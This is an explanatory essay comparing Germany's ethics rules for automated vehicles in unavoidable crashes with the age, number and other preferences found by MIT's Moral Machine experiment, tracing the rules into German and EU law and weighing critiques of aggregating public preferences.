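# Germany's ethics rules for automated driving and MIT's Moral Machine experiment

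## What the German rules say and what the Moral Machine found

Self-driving cars will sometimes face a crash that no manoeuvre can prevent, and someone has to decide beforehand what the software should do. A German government commission published rules for such cases in June 2017. In October 2018, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the results of the Moral Machine, an online game in which millions of people chose who should die in such crashes. The commission and the players agree on some points but not on age.

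In a hypothetical case, a car's brakes fail as it nears a pedestrian crossing, with a child in the lane ahead and an older person in the next lane. The car will kill the child if it stays on course and the older person if it swerves. Under the German rules, programmers may not make the car's choice depend on age. In choices of this kind, Moral Machine players spared the younger side about three times out of four.

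The Moral Machine game went online on 23 June 2016, and the commission first met on 30 September. According to the law firm Hunton, the transport ministry issued the commission's report on 20 June 2017. The government followed on 23 August with an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The MIT team collected answers until 20 December 2017 and published its paper on 24 October 2018, so the commission had no published results from the game to accept or reject. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) compared their findings with the German rules and named age as the point where the two clash.

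### The commission and its rules

The rules appear in the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a short report to the Federal Minister of Transport and Digital Infrastructure. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the fourteen-member commission. Its members included professors of law and philosophy, a board member of Daimler, Volkswagen's head of research and development, the president of the country's largest motoring club, the chairman of the consumer federation, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and a retired federal prosecutor. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the working group on unavoidable harm.

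Most of the 20 rules deal with topics other than crashes, such as liability, data and the handover of control between driver and car. On crashes, the commission first demands that engineers design vehicles so that critical situations do not arise. Rules 7, 8 and 9 cover the remaining dilemma situations, in which every available manoeuvre harms someone.

Under Rule 7, protecting human life has top priority when a hazard is unavoidable, and manufacturers must program the car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew this rule was rough. Hitting a road tanker, for example, is damage to property, but the spilled oil may then hurt people. The commission adopted the rule anyway because it considered it technically feasible and expected it to reduce accidents in most cases. When no person is at risk, the commission puts protecting highly developed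 animals ahead of preventing simple damage to property.

In Rule 8, the commission holds that a choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, and that nobody can standardise it in advance or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.

Rule 9 still limits what programmers may do. The first of its four sentences forbids "any distinction based on personal features" in an unavoidable accident, and lists age, gender and physical or mental constitution in brackets. Social status is not listed, but the word "any" suggests that the bracketed items are examples, in which case the ban covers status too.

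Next comes the ban on offsetting, the commission's word for setting some human lives against others, as in killing one person to save several.

The third sentence seems to take some of this back. "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable," the commission wrote. Under this rather guarded wording, a manufacturer may be justified in using such programming but doesn't have to. Christoph Lütge, a commission member who teaches at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), recalls in TUM's interview *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that the members debated this point a good deal before concluding that reducing the number of casualties can be justified.

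Last, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not. The rule does not define who counts as uninvolved. A bystander on the pavement clearly does, but a pedestrian in the middle of the road may not. Elsewhere in its report, the commission adds that a car's user has no duty to die for others, so the passenger's safety does not automatically come second.

These rules began as advice, but part of them is now law. The government's bill on autonomous driving, printed as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires every autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system. The system must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight them by personal features. The bill's paragraph on accident avoidance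 takes this ban from the ethics rules but does not expressly ban offsetting. The act came into force in July 2021 with few changes from the draft.

### How the game worked

The Moral Machine is a website that was open to anyone and eventually available in ten languages. A session consists of 13 dilemmas, each showing two drawings of a car whose brakes have suddenly failed. In one drawing the car stays on course and kills one group of characters, and in the other it swerves and kills a different group. Each group has one to five members, chosen from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The player must click on the preferable outcome and has no option to treat both groups equally, which some other surveys offer.

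The supplement to the paper, in which Awad and colleagues set out the design in full, shows how the software builds a session. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas test six factors, two dilemmas for each:

- species (humans or pets)
- number (more characters or fewer)
- age
- gender
- physical fitness
- social status

In an age dilemma, both groups are the same size, and each younger character has an older counterpart of the same gender in the other group. In a number dilemma, one group is a copy of the other with extra characters added. The remaining dilemma of the 13 is entirely random.

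Three more factors vary at random across all of these dilemmas. These structural features describe the situation rather than the people's characteristics: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and roughly 26 million possible dilemmas. At the end of a session, players see a summary of their choices next to the average of other players and can fill in a questionnaire on topics such as age, income and politics.

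About 2.3 million people took part. They made 39.61 million decisions, from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

### Reading the numbers

Awad and colleagues separated the effects of the nine factors using conjoint analysis, a technique for surveys in which people compare options that differ in several respects at once. For each factor, it gives an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the probability that players spare a group when one of the group's attributes changes, averaged over all the other attributes. The software assigned the other attributes at random, so younger and older groups were about equally likely to be in the car's path or to be crossing on a red light. The effects of those attributes therefore cancel out when the groups are compared, leaving the effect of age.

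The AMCE for age is 0.49. In a forced choice exactly one of the two groups survives, so if players spare the younger group with probability *p*, they spare the older group with probability 1 − *p*. The AMCE is the difference between the two:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, and therefore *p* = 0.745.

Players spared the young in roughly 74.5% of choices between young and old. This is a share of decisions, not of people, so it would be about the same if three quarters of players always spared the young and the rest never did, or if every player spared the young three times in four.

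Two details of the design affect what the 0.49 means. First, "young against old" would be more exactly called "younger against older", because it covers children against adults and adults against the elderly as well as children against the elderly. Second, the two groups in an age dilemma always differ in age in the main data. The team later added a few dilemmas that matched like with like, but kept them out of the main results so that the effects would keep a consistent meaning. Awad and colleagues expect that counting them equally would have roughly halved the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, since age, for example, can make no difference when both groups are equally old. The effect of number would have stayed the same. The 0.49 is therefore a fair measure of what players do when age separates the groups, but a poorer guide to how much age matters compared with number.

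### What players chose

The nine effects differ greatly in size. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A moderate preference for people crossing legally over jaywalkers came next. Preferences for higher social status (executives over the homeless), for the fit over the less fit, and for women over men were weaker but clear. Players leaned only slightly towards pedestrians over passengers. The smallest effect was for staying on course over swerving, at 0.06, or a split of 53 to 47. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) still compared 75 language-model configurations against these nine effects.

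Awad and colleagues also ranked the characters by how often players spared them when they stood alone. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest. Players were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult. The elderly man and the elderly woman ranked below the homeless person, and the criminal was the only human character who ranked lower than they did.

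To see how preferences varied between players, the researchers analysed the 492,921 who had completed the questionnaire. No trait they asked about reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both spared women more often, though the preference was stronger among women. Older players also favoured the young. That result is weaker than it sounds, because "older" here means the oldest quarter of a sample in which most people were in their twenties and thirties.

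Countries differed more than individuals did. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 players each, calculated all nine effects for every country, and used an algorithm to group countries with similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, including Germany. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and other countries of the Far East, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Latin America makes up most of the Southern cluster, which also includes France and some territories with a history of French rule.

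Age is one of the factors on which the clusters differ most. Countries in the Eastern cluster also favour the young, but much less strongly than countries elsewhere, while the preference is much stronger in the Southern cluster. Across 87 countries, it also rises with individualism, a standard measure of how far a culture emphasises the individual over the group (the correlation is 0.43). Awad and colleagues connect this with the respect that collectivist cultures give to older people.

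### What the researchers concede

The Moral Machine's players were self-selected. About 70% were men, and most had been to college. For the United States, the team reweighted the answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, and the strongest effects barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting assumes that people who play an online game about car crashes think like demographically similar people who don't, which the researchers admit is a strong assumption. They ask policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies want.

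The other large concession is the assumption that the car can identify with certainty who is ahead, such as a child, and who will die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. A real car would work with probabilities, such as a moderate chance of badly injuring someone who is probably an adult, and the game offers no evidence on how people would choose in that case. The Ethics Commission had a similar worry, noting that no existing technology could reliably assess the consequences of an accident in the way that textbook cases assume.

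### The nine factors against the rules

Awad and colleagues compared their results with the German rules on animals, numbers and age, and briefly mentioned jaywalking. The table extends the comparison to all nine factors, ordered by the strength of the players' preference.

| Factor | What players preferred | What the commission decided | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets (among the three strongest) | Rule 7: people come before animals | Agree |
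| Number | More lives over fewer (among the three strongest) | Rule 9: no offsetting, but programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable" | Left open |
| Age | Young over old (among the three strongest) | Rule 9: no distinction by age | Conflict |
| Legality | Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers (moderate) | No rule on jaywalking | Silent |
| Social status | Higher over lower (weaker) | Rule 9: no distinction by any personal feature, though status is not among the examples | Conflict |
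| Fitness | Fit over less fit (weaker) | Rule 9: no distinction by physical constitution | Conflict |
| Gender | Women over men (weaker) | Rule 9: no distinction by gender | Conflict |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Pedestrians (weak) | Rule 9 protects the uninvolved, but passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves | Left open |
| Swerving or staying | Staying on course (very weak) | No rule | Silent |

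Some of these verdicts are debatable. Awad and colleagues link jaywalking to the sentence about people who create mobility risks. In their data, players in poorer countries with weaker institutions are more lenient towards people who cross illegally, which they think limits how widely the German rule could apply. But the commission did not write that jaywalkers count as creators of risk, and the sentence could refer only to drivers and passengers.

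The German rules conflict with the preferences found by the Moral Machine on four factors, all of them personal features. Age stands out because the preference is much stronger than the others and because the commission names age expressly. Few people would defend programming a car to hit a homeless person and spare an executive, and Awad and colleagues do not defend it. But they expect a strong public backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child.

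The German rules and the Moral Machine results do not clash in this way over numbers, though they fit less closely than it may seem. Awad and colleagues read Rule 9 as taking no clear stance on sacrificing the few to spare the many, and report that such programming would have strong public support. But their data combine cases where the larger group survives because the car stays on course with cases where it survives because the car swerves into a smaller group that was in no danger. Swerving in those cases looks very much like the offsetting that the commission forbids. The commission thought a general program to keep injuries low might be justifiable if it was written before anyone knew who would be in the road. It reported that its members had not fully agreed about cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many of them to save, and it asked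 for further study.

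## The case for fixed principles

The Ethics Commission defended Rule 9 in about a page of its report, under the heading "No selection of humans, no offsetting of victims, but principle of damage minimization". It starts from the constitutional principle that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. On its own, this principle would seem to stop programmers from choosing victims by number as well as by age. The commission then adds a test based on risk, which allows programmers to consider numbers. Considering age seems to fail that test, though one argument for it is surprisingly strong.

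### Human dignity and the hijacked plane

The principle comes from a case about aircraft. In January 2003, little more than a year after the September 11 attacks, an armed man circled above Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. He landed and surrendered to police. Parliament later passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005, which allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Six people who often flew challenged the act.

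The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared this power void. One ground was technical and concerned the use of military weapons in disaster relief. The other was human dignity, guaranteed by Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The judges reasoned that hijackers already treat the passengers and crew as objects, and that a state that shoots the plane down does the same because it uses their deaths to save people on the ground.

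The judges called the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also held that the state could not justify killing the passengers by arguing that they would probably die anyway, because the constitution protects every life equally, however little of it is left. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means.

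The judges held that shooting the plane down would not violate dignity if only the attackers were aboard, because attackers create the danger themselves and can end it at any time. The last sentence of Rule 9 makes a similar distinction for people who help create the risks of traffic, though motorists, unlike the attackers, do not intend to harm anyone.

The judges' most useful statement on personal features is that everyone has dignity, regardless of their characteristics, physical or mental state, accomplishments or social status. This list largely overlaps with the examples in Rule 9 and adds social status. A state that ranked victims by age or fitness would have trouble reconciling the ranking with this statement, however popular the ranking was.

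The Ethics Commission says that a constitutional state nearly always weighs one interest against another and keeps absolute bans for a few extreme cases, such as the torture of prisoners. It concedes that lawyers and philosophers dispute the 2006 judgment, but holds that lawmakers should follow it. The judges ruled on killing by the state, and private companies build cars, so the judgment does not fit automated driving exactly. It fits better once parliament writes rules for the software, because the state then takes part in deciding whom the car hits.

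### Why an excuse cannot become a program

Rule 8 rests on a different worry, about who decides and when. In the commission's example, a car is on a hillside road with children playing ahead, and the driver can go over the cliff or risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer has already made that choice. The commission argues that even if the programmer chose what most people think right, someone other than the driver would have decided whether the driver lives. It also fears a paternalistic state that prescribes the correct way to die.

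The legal part of the argument depends on a distinction in German criminal law between an unlawful act and a blameworthy one. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver blameless. The court decides afterwards, knowing the special circumstances of the case. A programmer has to write a general instruction beforehand, with none of the pressure that might excuse a driver. Programming a car to make the same choice would therefore mean requiring an unlawful act that a court might only excuse.

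The judges in the aircraft case made a similar distinction. They ruled that parliament could not authorise in advance the shooting down of a plane, but left open how criminal law should treat someone who ordered or carried it out without authority.

Rule 8 cannot show that programmers should leave dilemmas alone, because a car with no instructions for them will still do something. If engineers program it to brake in its lane whatever happens, it will kill the people in that lane, and the engineers will have chosen this too. The rule supports the more modest conclusion that the more a program depends on judging particular people and circumstances, the harder it is to justify in advance. A ban on using age holds up well by this standard, because the car can obey it without judging anything.

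### Lowering everyone's risk

The commission still wanted to leave room for programming that reduces casualties. It argues that when programmers write the code, nobody knows yet who will be hurt, so each road user faces only a risk. If the program lowers the risk "to every single road user in equal measure", it serves everyone's interests, including those of the person the car later kills. The commission concludes that such a program could be compatible with human dignity. It has in mind a program that makes the car damage property rather than injure people, injure people rather than kill them, and harm as few people as possible.

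Its analogy is compulsory vaccination. A vaccine lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few of the people who receive it, and nobody can say beforehand who they will be. Everyone therefore has an interest in the programme, even the few it later harms.

To illustrate the test, suppose four people will soon be in front of a car whose brakes have failed, three on one path and one on the other. None of them knows which place will be theirs, and all places are equally likely. Each person's risk of dying is 3/4 if the car hits the group of three and 1/4 if it hits the person alone. Before they learn their places, all four have the same reason to want the car to spare the three.

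Now suppose that one of the four is a child, the others are older, and the car always spares the side with the child on it. In one case out of four, the child stands alone and the car kills all three older people. In the other three cases, the child is in the group of three and the car kills the one older person on the other path. The risk for each older person is:

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

| What the car does | Child's risk of death | Each older person's risk of death | Average number of deaths |
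|---|---|---|---|
| Always hits the three | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Always spares the three | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Always spares the child's side | 0 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Compared with sparing the three, the age rule doubles each older person's risk and kills more people on average, but it leaves even the older people better off than always hitting the three would. Without the words "in equal measure", a program that helped the old a little and the young a lot could therefore pass the test.

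Using age only to break ties does not justify an age rule, because the rule still shifts risk from one person to another without reducing the total. With one child and one older person on separate paths, a coin toss gives each of them a 1/2 chance of dying. An age rule gives the child a chance of 0 and the older person a chance of 1, and one person dies either way.

The illustration favors the numbers rule, however, because it assumes that each person is equally likely to be in any of the places. In reality, someone who usually walks alone will more often be the single person than one of the three. If she were always the single person, sparing the larger group would raise her risk from 1/2 under a coin toss to 1. Hardly any real program could meet the condition of equal risk reduction if it is taken literally. A looser reading would require only that the program ignores who people are and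 makes the roads safer for all broad groups of users. The commission probably needs something like this looser reading, but it did not say how equal the risk reduction must be.

### Fewer injuries without offsetting

The commission does not fully follow its own argument. It keeps the ban on offsetting and classes every killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong. It seems contradictory to call a program justifiable if every death it causes is a wrong.

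The commission answers by comparing collision-avoidance systems with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, that person has still been wronged, but the manufacturer is not liable as long as it took every reasonable step to keep such risks low. Likewise, a company may sell a driving system that makes everyone safer, even though anyone the system kills is still wronged.

This argument is convincing for most of what safety engineers do. A car that brakes earlier or leaves more room for cyclists reduces casualties without singling anyone out. The comparison with airbags works less well for the four people in the illustration. Unlike an airbag, a car that swerves into one person to avoid three steers towards someone, and its engineers knew that it would.

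The aircraft case makes the difficulty worse. The commission treats cars differently because nobody can identify the victims when the programmers write the code. But when parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane either. The judges overturned the power to shoot down such a plane even though most citizens could arguably have expected it to lower their own risk, since they spend far more time on the ground than in the air.

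The commission could reply that its argument appeals to people's interests, so it does not need the fictional consent that the judges ridiculed. It could also point out that under the act, a minister would have made the final decision about a particular plane with particular people aboard, while programmers finish a car's software before the journey starts. This difference is real but perhaps small, because the car also acts on particular people in an emergency.

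The permission to reduce injuries and the ban on offsetting conflict less when everyone is already in danger. If the brakes fail and there are people on every path, the car will kill someone whatever it does, and taking the path with the fewest people will kill the fewest. The commission found it reasonable to require the car to take that path, though its members did not fully agree.

Their hesitation is understandable, because the passengers on the hijacked plane and the people below were all in danger too. The best distinction is probably that the state could have refrained from killing the passengers, while a car with no free path will kill somebody whatever it does. That distinction does not help when the car could save three people only by swerving into a bystander who was safe. In that case, the commission's wording leaves little doubt that the ban on offsetting comes first.

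### Everyone is young first

Age differs from the other personal features because everyone who is old was once young, while few people are both rich and homeless in the course of their lives. A defender of the players' preference for sparing the young could therefore argue that risk should be measured over a whole lifetime. Each person would get extra protection in youth and less in old age, so the rule would treat everyone alike.

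Another illustration shows why this is attractive. Suppose each person faces exactly one dilemma, against someone from the other age group, and it is equally likely to come at 20 or at 70. People who survive it live to 80. If the car tosses a coin, each person has a 1/2 risk of dying in the dilemma. If the car always spares the younger person, the risk is 0 at 20 and 1 at 70, which again averages 1/2. The lifetime risk is the same, but the average number of years lost is not:

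- Coin toss: 1/2 × (1/2 × 60 + 1/2 × 10) = 17.5 years
- Sparing the younger person: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 10 = 5 years

A person choosing between these rules at birth would have good reason to prefer the second. It reduces everyone's risk of an early death equally, though it does not lower anyone's lifetime risk of dying in a crash.

One reply is that a person who is already 75 when the rule takes effect is disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited from it. This is a fair objection to introducing the rule now, and the commission's test does refer to every road user. But the objection would weaken over the decades, until everyone on the road had grown up under the rule.

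The aircraft case supplies a better reply. The judges held that the constitution protects people equally, however long they have left to live. They were answering the claim that doomed passengers had little left to lose, but the case for sparing the young also relies on how much life people have left. On the dignity view, an old woman at a crossing is entitled to equal protection now, and the extra protection she had at 20 does not make up for getting less. Equal risk reduction can therefore help to choose between programs only if they already treat the people at risk as equals.

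This reply leaves unclear why dignity can overrule a bargain that would benefit everyone from birth but not the bargain over numbers. A defender of the commission can answer that a program that counts people gives each of them the same weight, including the one who dies, while an age rule gives some people less. That answer is enough for anyone who accepts the equal worth of lives as the judges understood it. For someone who cares more about years of life, the difference between 5 and 17.5 is still a strong argument for an age rule.

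### From ethics rules to law

Parliament put the ban on weighing personal characteristics into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act in 2021. The current text (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) includes amendments up to May 2026 and keeps the original bill's wording, "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting by personal characteristics).

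In its explanatory notes to the bill, the government traced the constitutional requirements for such cases to the guarantees of dignity and life in Articles 1 and 2 of the Basic Law. It gave the features named in Rule 9 only as examples. On the problem behind Rule 8, the government reasoned that nobody could regulate every dilemma in advance without leaving gaps, so it preferred a general limit on programming to a catalogue of cases.

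The general wording also leaves gaps. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the act does not define personal characteristics and leaves unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone who obeys the law. They think the act plausibly rules out offsetting, given the views of the commission (on which Lütge sat) and of the constitutional judges. But they want a clear statement from the public authorities, because carmakers lack the moral legitimacy to settle the question themselves. The text also gives some support to the opposite reading, since it requires a system designed to reduce harm and does not mention numbers.

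The EU adopted a similar ban in August 2022 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the technical conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. When a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics", and it must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. Manufacturers therefore cannot sell cars that put their passengers first, but the rule does not oblige passengers to sacrifice themselves, an obligation Germany's Ethics Commission had ruled out. German law accepts EU approval, though a car must still meet the technical requirements of section 1e.

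These points are still in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of the rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking. A car parking itself may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. At such speeds, regulators can require that the dilemma not arise, as the Ethics Commission wanted for all vehicle design.

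Rules with a wider reach may follow. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road. The reports do not mention a ban on weighing personal characteristics, though the regulation could contain one that caused no debate.

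### Vulnerability and personal characteristics

Right after its ban, the EU regulation adds that a car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. This is puzzling because age and physical constitution affect how vulnerable people are.

The easiest solution is to define vulnerability by how people travel. Elsewhere in the regulation, the European Commission gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. A cyclist lacks the protection of a car body whether she is 20 or 80, and she gains it when she gets into a car. A car can therefore be programmed to account for this kind of vulnerability without weighing anyone's personal characteristics. Wheelchair users are a harder case, because a wheelchair is a way of travelling but also indicates something about the user's physical constitution.

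Timing also helps reconcile the two requirements, because the ban applies only once the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another. Before that point, a car can slow down near a child who might run into the road, or give an older pedestrian more time to cross, without shifting the risk to anyone else. If the requirements do conflict, the ban should prevail, because the regulation uses "shall" for the ban and only "should" for vulnerability.

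If vulnerability were read more broadly, as the chance of dying from a given impact, cars would often have to favour frail old people over healthy young adults, the reverse of what Moral Machine players wanted. The simpler valet-parking rules require the car to keep a safe distance from all road users. The manufacturer bases that distance on the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, so the same standard applies to everyone and the car does not need to rank anybody.

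## The case for giving public preferences weight

Germany's rules ban the use of age in crash decisions on grounds of human dignity, so the ban does not depend on public approval. The case for listening to the public starts with the practical concern that people may refuse to buy self-driving cars, or to share the road with them, if they find the cars' ethics repugnant.

### Acceptance and backlash

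Awad and colleagues make a fairly modest claim. They argue that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should handle dilemmas, the agreement "would be useless if citizens were to disagree with their solution" and kept driving themselves. If self-driving cars are safer, that refusal would lead to more deaths.

The Moral Machine researchers think that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that a government may decide not to give children special status. But such a government would have to explain its reasons and deal with the backlash that the researchers consider inevitable when a car kills a child.

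The Moral Machine is limited evidence of what people would buy or tolerate, since that may differ from what they prefer as players. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) cites an earlier survey by the Moral Machine group in which 76% of participants wanted cars to save the most lives. But when participants rated their willingness to buy on a scale from 1 to 100, a car that would sacrifice its owner scored 19, and a car that protected the owner and family scored 50. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required such cars to save the most lives.

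People may therefore reject a car whose rule they approve of, and presumably may also tolerate one whose rule they dislike. The survey supports the idea that a car's ethics affects its sales, but it concerned buyers' own safety, and few buyers have as much at stake in whether a car spares a young stranger or an old one. A child's death could cause a public outcry, but people might be just as angry if the car had no rule about age.

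### A vote on every crash

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went much further. They used the Moral Machine's data to build a system that could make the decisions itself. Three of the seven researchers also worked on the Moral Machine paper. Their method has four steps:

1. **Collect.** People compare pairs of outcomes. The team had about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million players, or roughly 14 each.
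2. **Learn.** For each player, software estimates how much weight the player gives to 23 features of an outcome. These are the numbers of each of the game's 20 characters, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
3. **Summarise.** The software averages the weights of all players.
4. **Decide.** In a crash, the car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score.

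The model puts the probability that a player prefers one outcome to another at Φ(*β*·*x* − *β*·*z*), where *β* is the player's weights, *x* and *z* are the features of the two outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The wider the gap between the two scores, *β*·*x* and *β*·*z*, the more predictable the choice. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under this model, the outcome with the highest average score is also an acceptable winner under most common voting rules. The car can therefore choose that outcome in a split second without holding a vote.

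Suppose a system averages the weights that three voters give to survivors. One voter gives a child 1 and an older person 0.4, while the other two give both 0.7. The averages are 0.8 for the child and 0.6 for the older person. The car would therefore spare two older people over one child (1.2 against 0.8), but it would always spare one child over one older person, even though two of the three voters saw no difference between them. The system cannot record the Ethics Commission's view that age must not count, and it treats anyone who holds that view as indifferent. It would probably also turn the Moral Machine players' three-to-one preference for the young into a fixed rule whenever the two sides were otherwise alike.

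The averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote in 98.2% of test cases with two options and in 95.1% of cases with ten, so averaging loses little information. These figures do not show that the individual models are right, and 14 answers per player is not much data to learn from. In a test with artificial voters, models that had learned from 30 answers each found the correct winner 84.3% of the time. Some of the researchers later worked on a similar system for a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen people who knew the work served as voters. Many of them answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

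Noothigattu and colleagues presented their car system as a proof of concept, meant only for cases that the law does not settle, and doubted whether gender and profession should count at all. Since 2021, German law has forbidden cars to weigh personal features, which are the only differences between most of the 20 characters, so little of the system could be used there. It could still consider species, number and perhaps legality, but EU rules forbid cars to put passengers first.

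Averaging also gives minorities less than their share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, imagine two groups whose members all agree within their group. They treat each group's weights as an arrow, so that the angle *φ* between the arrows measures how far the groups disagree. The average points in a direction between the two, at an angle *δ* from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins a fraction *δ*/*φ* of the disputed cases. For a minority that makes up a share *α* of the population:

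tan *δ* = *α* sin *φ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *φ*)

When the arrows representing the two groups' preferences are at right angles, a minority of 25% wins about 20% of disputes. At 150 degrees it wins only about 9%, so a minority loses more of its influence the more it disagrees with the majority. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can also exaggerate its views until the average matches what it actually wants. Whenever the two groups settle on stable strategies, the majority wins every dispute.

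One option is to pick a voter at random and follow that person's preferences, which removes the incentive to lie but could let a single eccentric decide who dies. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules meant to give each group fair influence over a series of decisions. In its tests, each voter is a model of one country's Moral Machine answers. For cars, such a rule might spare the young in one crash and the old in the next so that each group of voters gets its share of the decisions, which would be hard to explain to the victims' families.

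Researchers are still working on teaching cars from people's answers. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a component that learns from human feedback, once under a utilitarian rule to minimise casualties and once under a Kantian rule against using people as instruments. It reports that the two theories are not equally learnable. This finding about training does not settle whether people's answers should decide how cars behave.

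### Whether a poll can justify a rule

Armin Grunwald, who heads a technology-assessment institute in Karlsruhe, thinks public preferences should not be given weight. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, he argues that neither games nor polls can show which norms are ethically permissible. If polls could, he says, one held after any terrible crime would almost certainly bring in the death penalty. He accuses Awad and colleagues of the naturalistic fallacy, deriving what ought to be from what is, and calls it a beginner's mistake. Grunwald sat on the Ethics Commission and says this shaped his view.

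Grunwald's charge doesn't address the argument about acceptance. If public rejection of self-driving cars would lead to deaths, policymakers have a reason to care what people will accept, even if people are wrong. But Grunwald has a point where Awad and colleagues depart from this argument. Near the end of their paper, they describe machine ethics as an opportunity to decide together what is right and to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

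The same problem affects research that uses the game to evaluate language models. Takemoto measures a model's alignment with people by the distance between its nine effects and those of the players. Suppose a model ignored age, as German law requires of cars, and matched the players on everything else. It would be 0.49 away from them, and a model that also favoured the young as strongly as they did would count as better aligned. But resembling the players more closely may not make a model better.

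The philosopher John Harris attacks the Moral Machine project in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). As he reads it, the researchers find out what the public prefers, claim popular acceptance on that basis, and treat that acceptance as a moral licence to program cars that kill people outside to save those inside. He thinks the argument fails at every step. Savulescu and colleagues quote him calling the work "useless" and the idea of letting preferences decide who lives "outrageous in the extreme".

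Harris is right that agreement does not make a choice morally permissible, but Awad and colleagues explicitly deny that policymakers must follow public opinion. The last step of his argument also does not fit their results, since players slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. His criticism applies better to the voting system, although even there the law takes priority.

*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) makes the less familiar objection that the game treats a question about society as a question about one driver. A rule for every car has effects that a single choice does not. For example, older people might avoid walking near traffic if they knew every car ranked them last. Researchers could partly address this objection by asking people about policies and their effects instead of single crashes.

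### What the law already excludes

Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law and legal ethics in Freiburg, welcomes a debate before automated cars arrive but says that binding rules already exist. More than 160 states have committed themselves to human rights treaties that protect life and forbid discrimination. She told the Science Media Center that states therefore cannot turn discriminatory intuitions into law. She argues that intuitions must be tested against principles because intuitions reflect a society's prejudices.

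Some preferences in the Moral Machine data vary with social conditions, which makes them poor evidence of what anyone deserves. Awad and colleagues found that players from countries with more economic inequality more strongly favoured sparing people of high status. They also found that the preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women have better prospects of health and survival.

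Her argument is very strong for status and gender but less simple for age. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination in the rights it protects. Its list of grounds includes sex, race and birth and ends with "other status", but it does not name age. Governments also use age to decide who can vote or draw a pension. A defender of Rule 9 can reply that the right to life is different, because the Convention allows the state to take life only in a few situations, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. Those situations do not include choosing the older victim in a crash, but they do not include choosing the smaller group either. The reply may therefore also rule out programming cars to harm fewer people, which the Ethics Commission wanted to leave possible.

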